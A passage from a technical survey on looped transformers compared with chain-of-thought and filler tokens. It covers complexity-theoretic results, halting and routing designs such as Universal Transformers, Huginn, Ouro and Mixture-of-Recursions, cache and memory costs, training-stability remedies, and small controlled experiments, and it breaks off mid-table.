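Some attention heads in this construction read later positions as well as earlier ones, which the heads of a GPT-style model can't do. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that adding more filler tokens can make up for this. The transformer uses these tokens to hold one copy of the sequence per layer, and each copy reads all of the copy before it.

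*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives a construction that stores the table in the vectors instead. Each point gets one token, whose vector records which points it can reach, and attention merges in the records of those points. A single layer then needs 1 + log₂ D loops, rounded up, for paths of D links. For 64 links, it needs seven loops, 65 tokens and vectors of 130 numbers. The proof relies on attention in both directions and on a thresholding step that real models don't have, and the vectors must get longer as the graph grows.

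A written search that follows one link at a time needs 64 steps for the same path, and it needs that few only because the path has no branches. In a general graph, the search must also record where it has been. Tomlinson and colleagues construct a search that, for each point it reaches, writes a token for every point in the graph to record whether it has visited that point or still has to. With 65 points, this can take about 4,300 tokens.

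Doubling takes fewer sequential steps but more total work. Six loops check about 1.6 million triples, most of which contribute nothing to the answer.

### Reproducing written steps in a loop

Loops can also copy what a chain of thought does, step by step. Saunshi and colleagues proved that if a transformer writes m tokens, always choosing the highest-scoring one, then a looped transformer can produce the same tokens in m loops. Its input is the original text followed by m dummy tokens, which serve as blank spaces. Each loop does the following:

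1. The layers of the original transformer run at every position.
2. Feed-forward layers find the highest-scoring token at each position and put that token's input vector in place of the output.
3. An attention layer moves every result one position to the right.
4. Each position compares its number with a loop counter, and either accepts the new vector or keeps what it had before the loop.

The first loop fills the first blank with the first written token. The second loop reads that token and fills the second blank, and so on. Each later blank holds a meaningless value until its own loop fills it. The comparison with the counter keeps the original text and the finished tokens from being overwritten.

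The looped block needs a few more layers and attention heads than the original transformer. For an input of n tokens and a chain of m tokens, its vectors need about 3 log₂(n + m) extra numbers, which is 33 when n and m are both 1,000. The largest addition is for choosing the highest-scoring token, because the proof compares every vocabulary entry with every other. With a vocabulary of 128,000, that takes a layer of about 16 billion units. Comparing the entries in pairs and keeping the higher-scoring one from each pair, round after round, would need far fewer units but about 17 rounds.

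The loop also repeats a great deal of computation. In the same example, 1,000 loops over 2,000 positions process 2 million positions in total, while ordinary generation with a KV cache processes about 2,000. The theorem shows that loops can do at least as much as the same number of written steps if the model doesn't sample, but it doesn't show that replacing text with loops saves anything.

Saunshi and colleagues also show that looping a single layer can replace any stack of layers. The looped layer contains the original's distinct layers side by side, and a counter switches on the right one in each loop. For a stack of 32 different layers, the result is a layer about 32 times as wide that runs 32 times. This saves no parameters and multiplies the computation, so looping is efficient only when the steps of a computation resemble each other.

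Running a computer program fits that condition, because a processor repeats the same cycle for every instruction. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) built a looped transformer that works this way. Its input has sections for commands, memory and a scratchpad. In each loop, the layers copy the current command and the numbers it refers to into the scratchpad, carry out the operation, write the result back to memory and move a pointer to the next command.

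A looped transformer with nine layers and two attention heads can act as a computer with a single instruction, which subtracts the number at address A from the number at address B and jumps to another command if the result is zero or less. Programs built from this instruction can express any algorithm. To add 3 to 5, for example, the first loop subtracts 3 from a cell containing 0, giving −3, and the second subtracts −3 from 5, giving 8. With 13 layers and a larger set of operations, Giannou and colleagues' transformers can invert matrices or train a small neural network by gradient descent.

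The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the program, but the length of the input sequence limits the memory. Giannou and colleagues set all the weights by hand and caution that their constructions have nothing in common with how real language models are trained. Their machine executes one command per loop, so it is as sequential as written steps.

### Loops follow depth, written steps follow size

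To compare chain of thought and looping in general, *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) describes a computation as a graph. Each node is an operation, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second uses the result of the first. Size and depth mean the same as they do for circuits.

A chain of thought can compute one node of a computation graph per token, so the number of tokens is proportional to the graph's size. Each loop can compute all the nodes at the same level at once, so the number of loops is proportional to the graph's depth. A circuit with 1,000 levels of 100 gates each takes about 100,000 tokens or about 1,000 loops.

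A looped transformer has to store a whole level of results in a sequence of fixed length, whereas written text gets longer as it goes. Xu and Sato's first paper therefore assumes that the computation never holds more than about n results at a time. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) drops this assumption and instead lets the vectors and the number of parameters grow with the graph, so longer inputs require larger models. The chain-of-thought model's parameter count depends only on how hard the individual operations are. The same findings hold for models that feed the final vector back as the next position's input instead of choosing a token.

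For yes-or-no problems, the second paper proves that (log n)ᵏ loops solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while (log n)ᵏ written tokens can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. The bound on written tokens extends the argument for logarithmic chains. With n = 1,024 and k = 2, the 100 tokens divide into ten blocks of ten. A circuit can try all possible contents of a block in parallel, so each block takes constant depth and the whole chain takes about ten rounds. If TC¹ and TC² differ, a hundred loops can't be compressed this way, because each loop passes on far more information than one token and there are too many possibilities to try.

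Looping is no more powerful than chain of thought when both can run for polynomially many steps. Loops can reproduce written steps, and an ordinary computer can simulate either model in polynomial time, so without sampling both solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the hardest problems in P, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, cannot be solved with any polylogarithmic number of loops unless NC equals P. Looping saves many sequential steps only when a computation's depth is much smaller than its size.

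Small trained models also needed fewer loops than written steps. Xu and Sato tested the composition of 64 permutations. The looped model scored 0.8% with four loops, which matches random guessing among 120 permutations, and 100% with six, which is log₂ 64. The chain-of-thought model scored 0.8% with 16 written steps and 100% with 32. On connectivity in graphs of size 32, the looped model scored 99.0% with six loops, while the chain-of-thought model scored 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. Xu and Sato trained the chain-of-thought model on steps from sequential algorithms and left some out to make the shorter chains, so a chain designed to be short might do better.

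A loop in these models recomputes every position, while a written step computes only one new position, so comparing them one for one seems to favor the loop. Xu and Sato argue that the two take about the same time, because generating one token requires a lot of data from memory but little arithmetic, which leaves much of the hardware idle and available for the loop's extra computation. They report no timings. For an input of 100,000 tokens, a loop does 100,000 times as many layer computations as a written step through the same block, which is too many for the idle hardware to do without adding time.

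### Random choices

Sampling a token, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, introduces a random choice that the model can use in later steps. A standard loop has no such randomness, because the same input always produces the same vectors. Xu and Sato show that this difference can matter for estimating how many solutions a problem has.

One of their examples is counting how many settings of true-or-false variables satisfy at least one of several conditions. Suppose there are four variables. The first condition requires variables 1 and 2 to be true, and the second requires variables 3 and 4 to be true. Each condition holds for four settings, and one setting satisfies both, so the correct count is seven.

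With many variables and conditions, listing all the settings takes too long. Testing random settings also fails when only a tiny fraction of them satisfy any condition. A better method picks a random condition, then a random setting that satisfies it, and counts a hit if the setting satisfies no earlier condition on the list. The example has eight pairs of a condition and a setting that satisfies it, and seven of them are hits. If about 7/8 of the trials are hits, the estimate is 8 × 7/8 = 7.

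This method gives an estimate within any chosen percentage of the right answer, with high probability, in polynomial time. Nobody knows a deterministic method that does as well. Xu and Sato proved that if some problems of this general kind have efficient randomised approximations but no efficient deterministic ones, then a chain of thought with polynomially many sampled tokens can approximate counts that no deterministic loop with polynomially many repeats can. The same holds for choosing a solution uniformly at random, because a model that builds a solution token by token has to give each token the right probability, which is a ratio of two counts.

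The assumption is less secure than TC0 ≠ NC1, because many complexity theorists expect every efficient randomised algorithm to have an efficient deterministic counterpart. If they are right, there is no gap.

The advantage also comes from the random choices rather than from the text. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes looped transformers that receive random noise as an additional input. This departs from the standard definition but is easy to do. Sampling a token is equivalent to adding suitable noise to the tokens' scores and picking the token with the highest result, so the loop of Saunshi and colleagues could also reproduce sampled text if it received that noise as input.

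### Filler tokens with and without loops

Filler tokens let a transformer check many cases at once. Suppose it must determine whether a list of 100 numbers contains three that add up to zero. One attention layer compares pairs of positions, and there are 10,000 pairs but a million triples. With a million filler tokens, the transformer can use each one to fetch and add the numbers in a different triple. The last token then attends to all the others to check whether any sum is zero. The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the list.

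Merrill and Sabharwal's paper on padding generalises this method. Every problem in TC0 corresponds to a logical formula about positions in the input, built from phrases such as "there is a position i", "for every position i" and "for most pairs of positions i and j". If the formula has k variables, nᵏ filler tokens can represent all combinations of their values, and each layer evaluates one level of the formula at every token at once. Fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens therefore solve exactly the problems in TC0. Li and colleagues needed vectors that grow with the input to cover all of TC0, but with filler tokens one set of parameters works for every input length.

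Transformers with polynomially many filler tokens and (log n)ᵈ loops solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, for every d of at least 1. Together, these classes make up NC.

The proof builds on graph connectivity. A padded transformer can translate every problem in NL into the question of whether a path connects two points in a graph. It can answer that question with log n loops, so log n loops are enough for all of NL. NL includes every problem solvable with logarithmic memory, so the transformer can also perform more complicated translations. In particular, it can reduce any problem in TCᵈ to evaluating a circuit with about (log n)ᵈ levels, which a loop can do level by level.

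These results use a simplified form of attention, in which each head averages over its highest-scoring positions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) extends them to ordinary softmax attention, although the sharpness of the softmax may then have to depend on the input length. Longer vectors add no power once each position has enough bits to store its own index. With a constant number of bits per number, (log n)ᵈ loops give ACᵈ instead of TCᵈ, and precision beyond logarithmic adds no power.

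### Memory and mixed designs

A looped transformer usually carries a vector for every position from one loop to the next. Some designs carry only a small summary, and Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, shows that this restricts them however long they run. A summary of eight vectors, each containing 4,096 16-bit numbers, holds about 524,000 bits, whether the input has a thousand tokens or a million. The loop can reread the input any number of times, but it can carry intermediate results forward only in that summary.

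An ordinary program can therefore simulate the loop with little more memory than the summary needs. If the summary grows only polylogarithmically with the input, the loop can't solve the hardest problems in P, assuming those problems need more memory than that. A chain of thought can solve them because every written token adds to its memory. Standard looped transformers also avoid this restriction. With 10,000 positions of the same size, they carry about 655 million bits.

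A model can also loop several times for each token it writes. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) construct a transformer that carries out L steps of a computation per token, one per loop. With three loops per token, the visible tokens record the state after steps 6, 9, 12 and so on. The states after steps 7 and 8 exist only inside the loop.

Each loop, like a layer in an ordinary stack, can read only what the same loop produced at earlier tokens. Zhou and Lu work within this limit by storing the data in queues, where each value comes up for use a fixed number of steps after the machine stored it. They choose the length of every queue so that this delay is a multiple of L, the number of loops per token. With three loops per token and a delay of six steps, for example, each value comes up two tokens later, in the same loop that stored it.

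Running L loops per token, with one step of the simulation in each loop, takes L times fewer written tokens than running one step per token. It also reduces the number of earlier positions that attention has to reach by the same factor. The number of sequential steps doesn't change. The total size of the cache doesn't change either, because each token stores a separate set of keys and values for every loop. With ten loops per token, a computation of 3,000 steps still takes 3,000 sequential steps, but it writes 300 tokens instead of 3,000.

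L can't exceed a limit that depends on how much memory the simulated machine uses. The construction also assumes that the cache already contains the input in the right arrangement, and Zhou and Lu don't prove that reading a prompt in the normal way would produce that arrangement. The written tokens are machine states, not sentences. Zhou and Lu suggest that such a computation could be hard to learn from text, because the training data would show only every L-th step.

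The table lists what each resource adds as the input length n grows, assuming that TC0 differs from NC1 and that the number of filler tokens is polynomial in n.

| Resource | What grows | What becomes computable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Serial depth and parameters | Only problems in TC0 if the number is fixed; all regular languages with about 4 log₂ n layers | A larger model for longer inputs |
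| Loops | Serial depth | All regular languages with about log n loops; all of P with polynomially many loops and dummy tokens | Another run of the block at every position, with no readable record |
| Written tokens | Serial depth and memory | Only problems in TC0 with about log n tokens; all regular languages with about n; all of P with polynomially many; randomised algorithms if the model samples | One forward pass after another |
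| Filler tokens | Width and working space | All of TC0 at fixed depth, and nothing more | More positions to process in parallel, such as n³ to check all triples |
| Filler tokens with loops | Width, working space and serial depth | Graph connectivity and the rest of NL with about log n loops; all of TCᵈ with (log n)ᵈ loops | Every loop processes all the filler tokens again |

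## How universal and looped transformers are built

The theorems about loops rely on hand-chosen weights. Someone training a looped model has to decide which layers repeat, whether later passes receive the original input again, how many times the loop runs and what makes it stop.

### The Universal Transformer and its halting rule

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Each is a single layer applied repeatedly. Before every repeat, the model adds to each vector a fixed pattern that encodes its position in the text and the repeat number, so the same weights can behave differently from one repeat to the next.

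One version runs a fixed number of steps, for example six. Another sets the number of steps separately for each token using Adaptive Computation Time, which Alex Graves devised in 2016 for older recurrent networks. At each step, a small learned layer turns the token's current vector into a halting probability between 0 and 1, and the model adds these probabilities up. While the sum stays within a threshold, each step's weight equals its halting probability. When the sum passes the threshold, the token halts, and the last step's weight is 1 minus the sum of the earlier weights.

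Suppose the threshold is 0.9, the halting probabilities at three successive steps are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and one entry of the token's vector is 10, 20 and 30 after those steps.

| Step | Sum of probabilities | Weight | Entry | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 |
| 3 | 1.3, so the token halts | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 30 | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 11 = 16.7 |

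The output is a blend of all three steps, so training can adjust the halting probabilities gradually. In the published code, each step mixes its result with the previous blend, which starts at zero. This gives 16.7, whereas averaging the three entries directly with the same weights would give 21. A token whose first halting probability is 0.95 stops after step 1, and its output is that step's result.

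The published code keeps applying the layer to every token until the last one has halted. Halting only fixes a token's blended output, so a token that halts after one step takes as much computation as one that runs for eight.

With the halting rule, Dehghani and colleagues' model took more steps on harder questions. On bAbI, a set of simple question-answering tasks, it averaged 2.3 steps per position when the answer depended on one fact in the story, 3.1 with two facts and 3.8 with three. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the halting model averaged 8.2 steps and had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 142. Models with eight and nine fixed steps had perplexities of 202 and 239, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain the halting model's lower perplexity. Halting made machine translation results slightly worse.

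Many later versions dropped Adaptive Computation Time. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) quotes the developers of PonderNet, a successor, who called it "notably unstable" and sensitive to the setting that trades accuracy against computation. It can also fail to add steps when a problem needs them. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a Universal Transformer with halting to decide whether one point in a graph can reach another. The number of steps barely grew with the length of the path, and accuracy fell to chance on paths of eight or more links.

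### Huginn

In ordinary transformers, the first and last layers differ from the rest, while the middle layers are similar enough that researchers can swap them. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues therefore looped only the middle layers in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and trained on about 800 billion tokens. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors, a core of four layers runs repeatedly, and two closing layers produce the prediction.

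The core works on a separate state, which starts as random numbers. In each loop, the model joins the current state to the opening layers' output, giving 10,560 numbers per token, and a learned matrix reduces these to 5,280. The core's four layers process the result, and their output becomes the next state.

Geiping and colleagues explain repeating the input at every loop by comparing it to gradient descent, which improves an answer in small steps and needs the data at each one. If the core received the input only at the start, its final state would depend entirely on its starting point. The random start encourages the core to converge to the same result wherever it begins.

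Huginn's developers also tried giving the core the number of the current loop, as the Universal Transformer does, but those models couldn't extrapolate, so Huginn's core doesn't receive that number. Some theoretical constructions need it, including the loop that reproduces written steps. To implement them, Huginn would have to keep count in its own state.

During training, the number of loops is random and averages about 32. Most draws are lower, but roughly one in twenty exceeds 64. To limit memory use, training backpropagates through only the last eight loops. If a pass has 40 loops, the core's weights receive gradients only from loops 33 to 40. The opening layers still receive gradients on every pass, because their output enters each of those loops.

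With 32 loops, the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. A user can choose a different number of loops after training or let the model stop automatically. To decide when to stop, Geiping and colleagues compare the next-token probabilities after successive loops using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Looping stops when the divergence falls below 0.0005. With only two possible tokens, a change from 90% and 10% to 91% and 9% gives a divergence of just under 0.0006, so looping continues, while a change to 90.5% and 9.5% gives about 0.00014, so it stops.

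This stopping rule needs no training. Huginn took on average 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, so the rule measures how quickly the prediction settles, which isn't necessarily how much reasoning a question needs. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, early stopping lowered its score only from 5.63 to 5.56.

Stopping early leaves gaps in the KV cache. If one token stops after 10 loops and the next runs for 20, the cache has no keys and values for the earlier token in loops 11 to 20. Huginn uses the ones from the earlier token's last loop instead. The same matrices produce the keys and values in every loop, so entries from different loops are compatible.

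### Ouro's exit gate

The Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* loop their whole stack of layers. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter model has 48, and both normally go through the stack four times. The developers made the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's 24 layers partway through training. They later fine-tuned both on worked reasoning examples to make the Ouro-Thinking models, which write a chain of thought as well as looping.

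After each loop, Ouro's exit gate computes the probability of stopping now, given that the token hasn't stopped already. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the chance of exiting is 0.1 at loop 1, 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 at loop 2, and 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27 at loop 3. Loop 4, the last, gets the remaining 0.27. The running totals are 0.1, 0.46, 0.73 and 1, and the model exits at the first loop where the total reaches a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.4 gives two loops, 0.5 gives three and 0.9 gives four. Ouro uses only the output of the chosen loop, whereas the Universal Transformer blends the outputs of several loops. The user can change the threshold after training.

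Without a correction, training would lead Ouro's gate to always pick the last loop. Ouro makes a prediction after every loop, and the training loss weights each prediction's error by the probability of exiting there. Later loops usually predict better, so training moves probability towards them. Their errors then count for more in the loss, so they improve further and gain still more probability. To prevent this, the developers added a term that rewards spreading the probability over all four loops.

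In a second stage, they froze the rest of the model and trained only the gate. For each token, they measured how much an extra loop reduced the prediction error and turned this into a target probability of continuing. With the published constants, an improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, and no improvement gives 0.44. The formula treats a loop that increases the error as no improvement, so the target never falls below 0.44 and the gate is never trained to stop with near certainty.

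The trained gate still did better than giving every token the same number of loops. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it reached 66% accuracy with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 67% with all four. A rule that stopped looping once the vectors changed little between loops came within one or two percentage points of the gate, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on learning when to stop.

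The saving in computation is so far mostly theoretical. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), Ouro's released code runs all four loops for every token and uses the gate only to choose which output to read. Variable depth also caused problems in reinforcement learning, because the standard software for fast text generation is designed for every token to follow the same path.

The gate can also collapse toward exiting too early. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a run of a similar model in which the gate learned early on to exit after the first loop. The later loops then received no training signal, and the model continued as a plain transformer. The loss curve looked normal throughout, so the only way to notice the collapse was to monitor the exit probabilities.

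### Routing in Mixture-of-Recursions

To save computation, a model has to skip the loops that a token doesn't need. In *Mixture-of-Recursions*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small networks called routers to assign loops to tokens from the start of training, and compared two kinds of routing.

In expert-choice routing, each loop selects the tokens it will process. With nine tokens and up to three loops, for example, all nine go through the first loop, the six with the highest router scores go through the second, and three of those go through the third. This takes 9 + 6 + 3 = 18 token passes instead of 27, and the amount of work is known in advance.

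Whether the fourth token gets a third loop depends partly on the scores of tokens five to nine, which are available during training but not when the model generates text from left to right. Bae and colleagues therefore train an extra router, or add a term to the loss, so that the model can predict which tokens get another loop without seeing later ones.

Token-choice routing avoids the leak. A router processes each token's vector once, before the loops, and assigns the token one, two or three loops. Nothing guarantees that tokens are spread evenly across these counts, and every token might get three loops, so this method needs some way of balancing the load, such as a penalty for uneven assignments.

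Bae and colleagues also tested two ways of handling the cache. One stores keys and values only for the tokens active in each loop. In the example above, that means 18 sets instead of 27, but attention in the third loop covers only the three remaining tokens, so they can't use information from the six that left earlier. The other method stores the first loop's keys and values for all nine tokens and reuses them in every loop. This needs only a third of the memory of a full cache, but each loop still has to read the keys and values of all nine tokens, so generation remains slow.

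Some looped transformers, such as Huginn, repeat only the middle layers and have separate weights for the first and last layers. Others repeat the whole stack.

### Nanbeige4.2-3B and a comparison of depths

Nanbeige4.2-3B (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) passes every token through the full stack of layers twice, with no gate or router. The lab, part of the recruitment company Boss Zhipin, trained the model on 28 trillion tokens, more than three times Ouro's total, for use as a small general-purpose agent.

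The lab tried more than two passes, but the extra passes brought little further improvement, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. Training with the loop from the beginning worked significantly better than adding one to a finished model. The lab's explanation is that the layers need all of training to adapt to receiving their own output.

The table compares the models' effective depths.

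| Model | Distinct layers | Loops | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer, fixed version for LAMBADA | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Mixture-of-Recursions, a small example | 3 | 1 to 3, depending on the token | 3 to 9 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Huginn | 2 opening, 4 looped, 2 closing | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |

The theorems require the number of loops to grow with input length, but in most of these models it doesn't. Nanbeige4.2-3B always runs two loops and Ouro normally runs at most four, so the TC0 bound still applies to both. Huginn could run more on longer inputs, but only if the user or the stopping rule raised the number.

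### What looping saves

Looping reduces the number of weights a model has to store. At 16 bits per weight, Ouro 2.6B takes up 5.2 gigabytes, while a model with 192 different layers of the same size would need about 20 gigabytes. Having fewer weights also reduces the data that chips must exchange during training, which Geiping and colleagues cite as an advantage of the design.

Looping layers doesn't save computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that pretraining Huginn, which stores 3.5 billion parameters, took nearly as much computation as pretraining an ordinary model with 32 billion. Each loop also has to wait for the previous one, so the delay per token grows with the number of loops, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes.

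The cache normally doesn't shrink either, since each loop stores its own keys and values. In Ouro 2.6B, every layer application stores a key and a value of 2,048 numbers each. The 192 applications take about 1.6 megabytes per token, or 50 gigabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens. This is almost ten times the size of the model's weights and four times what its 48 layers would need without looping.

Several groups have tried to share the cache between loops, with mixed results. Huginn can reuse a fixed number of cache slots. With 16 slots, for example, the 17th loop overwrites the first loop's entry. Its MT-Bench score didn't fall even with four slots. This sharing also lets early loops at a new token read the results of late loops at previous tokens, which affects calculations of hidden serial depth.

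Ouro needs all four loops' keys and values when processing the prompt. Sharing them between loops at that stage lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by more than ten points. During generation, the last loop's keys and values are enough. With only those, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 78.85 on GSM8K, against 78.92 with the full cache, and lost two points on the harder MATH-500. With only the first loop's keys and values, its GSM8K score fell to 18.73.

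The Nanbeige lab also tested sharing one cache between loops. This halved the cache memory but consistently reduced the gain from looping, so the released model keeps both sets of cached keys and values.

The extra memory matters most on small machines, which are also where a model with few weights is most useful. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, ran the model on a laptop-class chip with 32 gibibytes of memory. The longest tested prompt it could process in one piece was 4,096 tokens. Feeding in the prompt 256 tokens at a time raised the limit to 11,231 tokens but made 1,024-token prompts slower to process. According to Halloran, the second pass doubles the peak memory that attention needs. Software can avoid this by discarding the first pass's attention scores before starting the second, but the computation and the cache are still doubled.

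### Why more loops make training unstable

Huginn's first two large training runs failed. In the first, each loop made the vectors at different positions more alike, until every token had the same vector. In the second, the core learned to ignore the incoming state, so the model predicted no better with 32 loops than with one. The third run succeeded after Geiping and colleagues rescaled the vectors before and after each part of a layer and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, from 0.0004 in the first run to 0.00004. Ouro's developers started with eight loops and reduced them to four when the loss began to spike.

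Repeating the same layers amplifies small errors. If one pass makes a vector 20% longer, 12 passes make it almost nine times as long. In an ordinary stack, one layer can offset the growth caused by another, but a loop repeats the same growth on every pass.

Training updates also add up across loops. The update to a shared weight is the sum of the changes that would help in each loop, and the new weight then acts in every loop. If each of four loops would change the weight by one unit in the same direction, the weight changes by four units and acts four times, so the output shifts by 16. Four separate layers, each changed by one unit, would shift it by four.

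In *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this in a six-layer model. The loss was higher with nine loops than with six for most of the first 2,000 updates. With 12 loops, the loss stopped falling while the vectors kept growing, even though every layer rescaled its output.

Their remedy gives every layer direct access to the previous loop's result, which normally enters only at the first layer. Adding that result to the vectors could make the vectors grow further, so each layer uses it as the query in attention, with keys and values from the current loop. The previous result determines what a layer looks up, but the output is a weighted average of current values, which limits its size. This requires no new weights, and models with 12 loops trained stably. The largest models they describe have 318 million parameters.

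*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) focused on how designs like Huginn carry their state from one loop to the next. Leaving out attention and the feed-forward networks, each new state is the old one times a matrix A, plus a contribution from the input. If A is a single number, the state starts at zero and the input is 1 in each loop, then the state after 32 loops depends sharply on A.

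| A | State after 32 loops |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.7, close to its limit of 10 |
| 1.0 | 32, growing by 1 per loop |
| 1.1 | 201, growing faster each time |

Some earlier looped models add the input to the old state, which corresponds to A = 1. Huginn learns the matrix A without restrictions. Prairie and colleagues found that failed runs had learned matrices whose spectral radius, the long-run growth factor per loop, was at least 1. Parcae therefore replaces the matrix with a separate factor for each entry of the state vector and computes these factors using exponentials so that they always lie between 0 and 1.

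Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, from 0.0002 to 0.001. A looped model with extra rescaling trained successfully only at the lowest two, and an unmodified one only at the lowest. Parcae's constraint also makes the original state fade. If each loop multiplies the state by 0.9, only about 3% of it remains after 32 loops, so attention and the feed-forward networks must preserve any information that a long computation needs later.

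Parcae also draws a separate random number of loops for each training text, whereas Huginn used one number for a whole group of texts. In a model with 140 million parameters, this change reduced the loss with a single loop from 8.99 to 3.38 and left the loss with eight loops almost unchanged.

A third remedy adjusts the size of the updates. *DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from DeepNorm, a method for training very deep ordinary transformers. DeepNorm multiplies the old vector by a factor α before adding a layer's output, and multiplies the layer's initial weights by a small factor β. The smaller the ratio β/α, the less each update disturbs the final output. The choice of α and β assumes that every layer has its own weights, so it doesn't account for the 16-fold shift in the example above.

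For an effective depth of N, DeepNorm uses α = (2N)^(1/4) and β = (8N)^(−1/4). DeepLoop changes the exponents to 1/2 and −1/2. With 12 layers and four loops, N is 48, so the change raises α from 3.1 to 9.8 and lowers β from 0.23 to 0.05, making β/α about 14 times smaller. DeepLoop's exponents assume the worst case, in which all loops push a weight in the same direction. If the loops' effects are unrelated, DeepNorm's original exponents are enough.

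In models the size of GPT-2 small and medium, DeepLoop made no real difference without looping but lowered validation loss at every higher loop count. Like the other two remedies, it has been tested only on models smaller than Ouro 2.6B or Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose developers kept training stable mainly by using few loops.

Besides stability, a reason to use fewer loops is that later loops may barely change the loss. *Closing the Loop* trained a model with eight loops using Ouro's original settings and found that loops five to eight each changed the loss by about 0.01 or less, so its main run used four loops from the start.

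## Controlled experiments on whether trained models use the added steps

The theorems on loops and written steps show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, several groups have trained small models from scratch on one task at a time, choosing tasks of known serial difficulty and varying the number of layers, loops or written steps.

### Written steps in shallow models

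Li and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on four tasks:

- composing a list of permutations of five objects
- squaring a number r again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime p (with r = 2 and p = 11, the results are 4, 5, 3, 9 and so on)
- evaluating a random circuit from a list of its gates
- adding numbers modulo 7, an easier task that a shallow model can solve in one pass

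All the models used vectors of 512 numbers, which gave them about 3 million parameters per layer. Training took a million updates, each on 64 newly generated examples, so memorising earlier examples helped little.

Li and colleagues trained one group of models to give the answer directly and another on examples that wrote out the intermediate results first, such as the running products of the permutations. To test whether written steps help only because they reveal the method during training, they trained a third group with what they called hints. These models had to predict the intermediate results while reading the input but never read their own predictions back, so they received the same information as the second group without the extra serial computation.

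On the permutation task, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With written steps, even shallow models did well, and a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. On all three hard tasks, models did best with written steps, second best with hints, and worst when answering directly. Written steps helped most when the model had few layers. For addition modulo 7, shallow models with hints handled lists of moderate length, and written steps mattered mainly for long ones.

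Li and colleagues gave the model the correct chain and counted a success only if it predicted every token of that chain. A model that does this would also write the whole chain correctly on its own if it always picked the highest-scoring token.

The comparison with hints is good evidence that reading the steps back helps, beyond the benefit of training on them, but weaker evidence that the other models had too few layers. When p is prime, Fermat's little theorem allows the exponent in repeated squaring to be reduced modulo p − 1, so computing the result of n squarings takes only about log n steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't meet the conditions under which cryptographers consider the problem serial. The tree method for permutations also needs few layers when the lists are short. Some of the failures may therefore come from training rather than from a lack of depth.

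### How much length a layer buys

Merrill and Sabharwal got ordinary transformers to compose permutations without written steps. Like the models with hints, theirs had to predict the running product at every position. Training directly on long lists failed for them too, but training succeeded when they started with lists of two permutations and doubled the length in stages. They argue that the later products contribute only noise until the model gets the earlier ones right. Their format was also easier, because each permutation was a single token, while Li and colleagues used seven tokens per permutation (five digits and two brackets).

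According to formulas fitted to results with 100 million training sequences, a model of width 512 needs 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 layers to handle a list of n permutations, and a six-layer model of width w can handle 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 permutations. Both formulas give about 23 permutations for six layers and a width of 512. If the width formula held that far, a six-layer model would need a width of about 500 trillion to match the 24-layer model's 310 permutations.

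The measured 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the four in Merrill and Sabharwal's hand-built construction, though this doesn't prove that the trained models use a tree. A 24-layer model that composes 310 permutations averages about 13 per layer, and a table for 13 permutations at once would have more than 10²² entries, so the models must use some parallel method.

The exact coefficients are less certain. Merrill and Sabharwal counted only the best run at each size, and they made eight runs with 24 layers but only three at some other depths, which slightly favours the deepest models. The width formula is based on only four widths, from 128 to 1,024.

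### Loops in place of distinct layers

Saunshi and colleagues tested whether a model's layers have to differ from one another. They first trained models to add lists of three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. The vectors had 256 numbers, which gives about 0.8 million parameters per layer, and training used about 200 million examples. The table shows the best of three runs for each model.

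| Distinct layers | Loops | Accuracy, 8 numbers | Accuracy, 32 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
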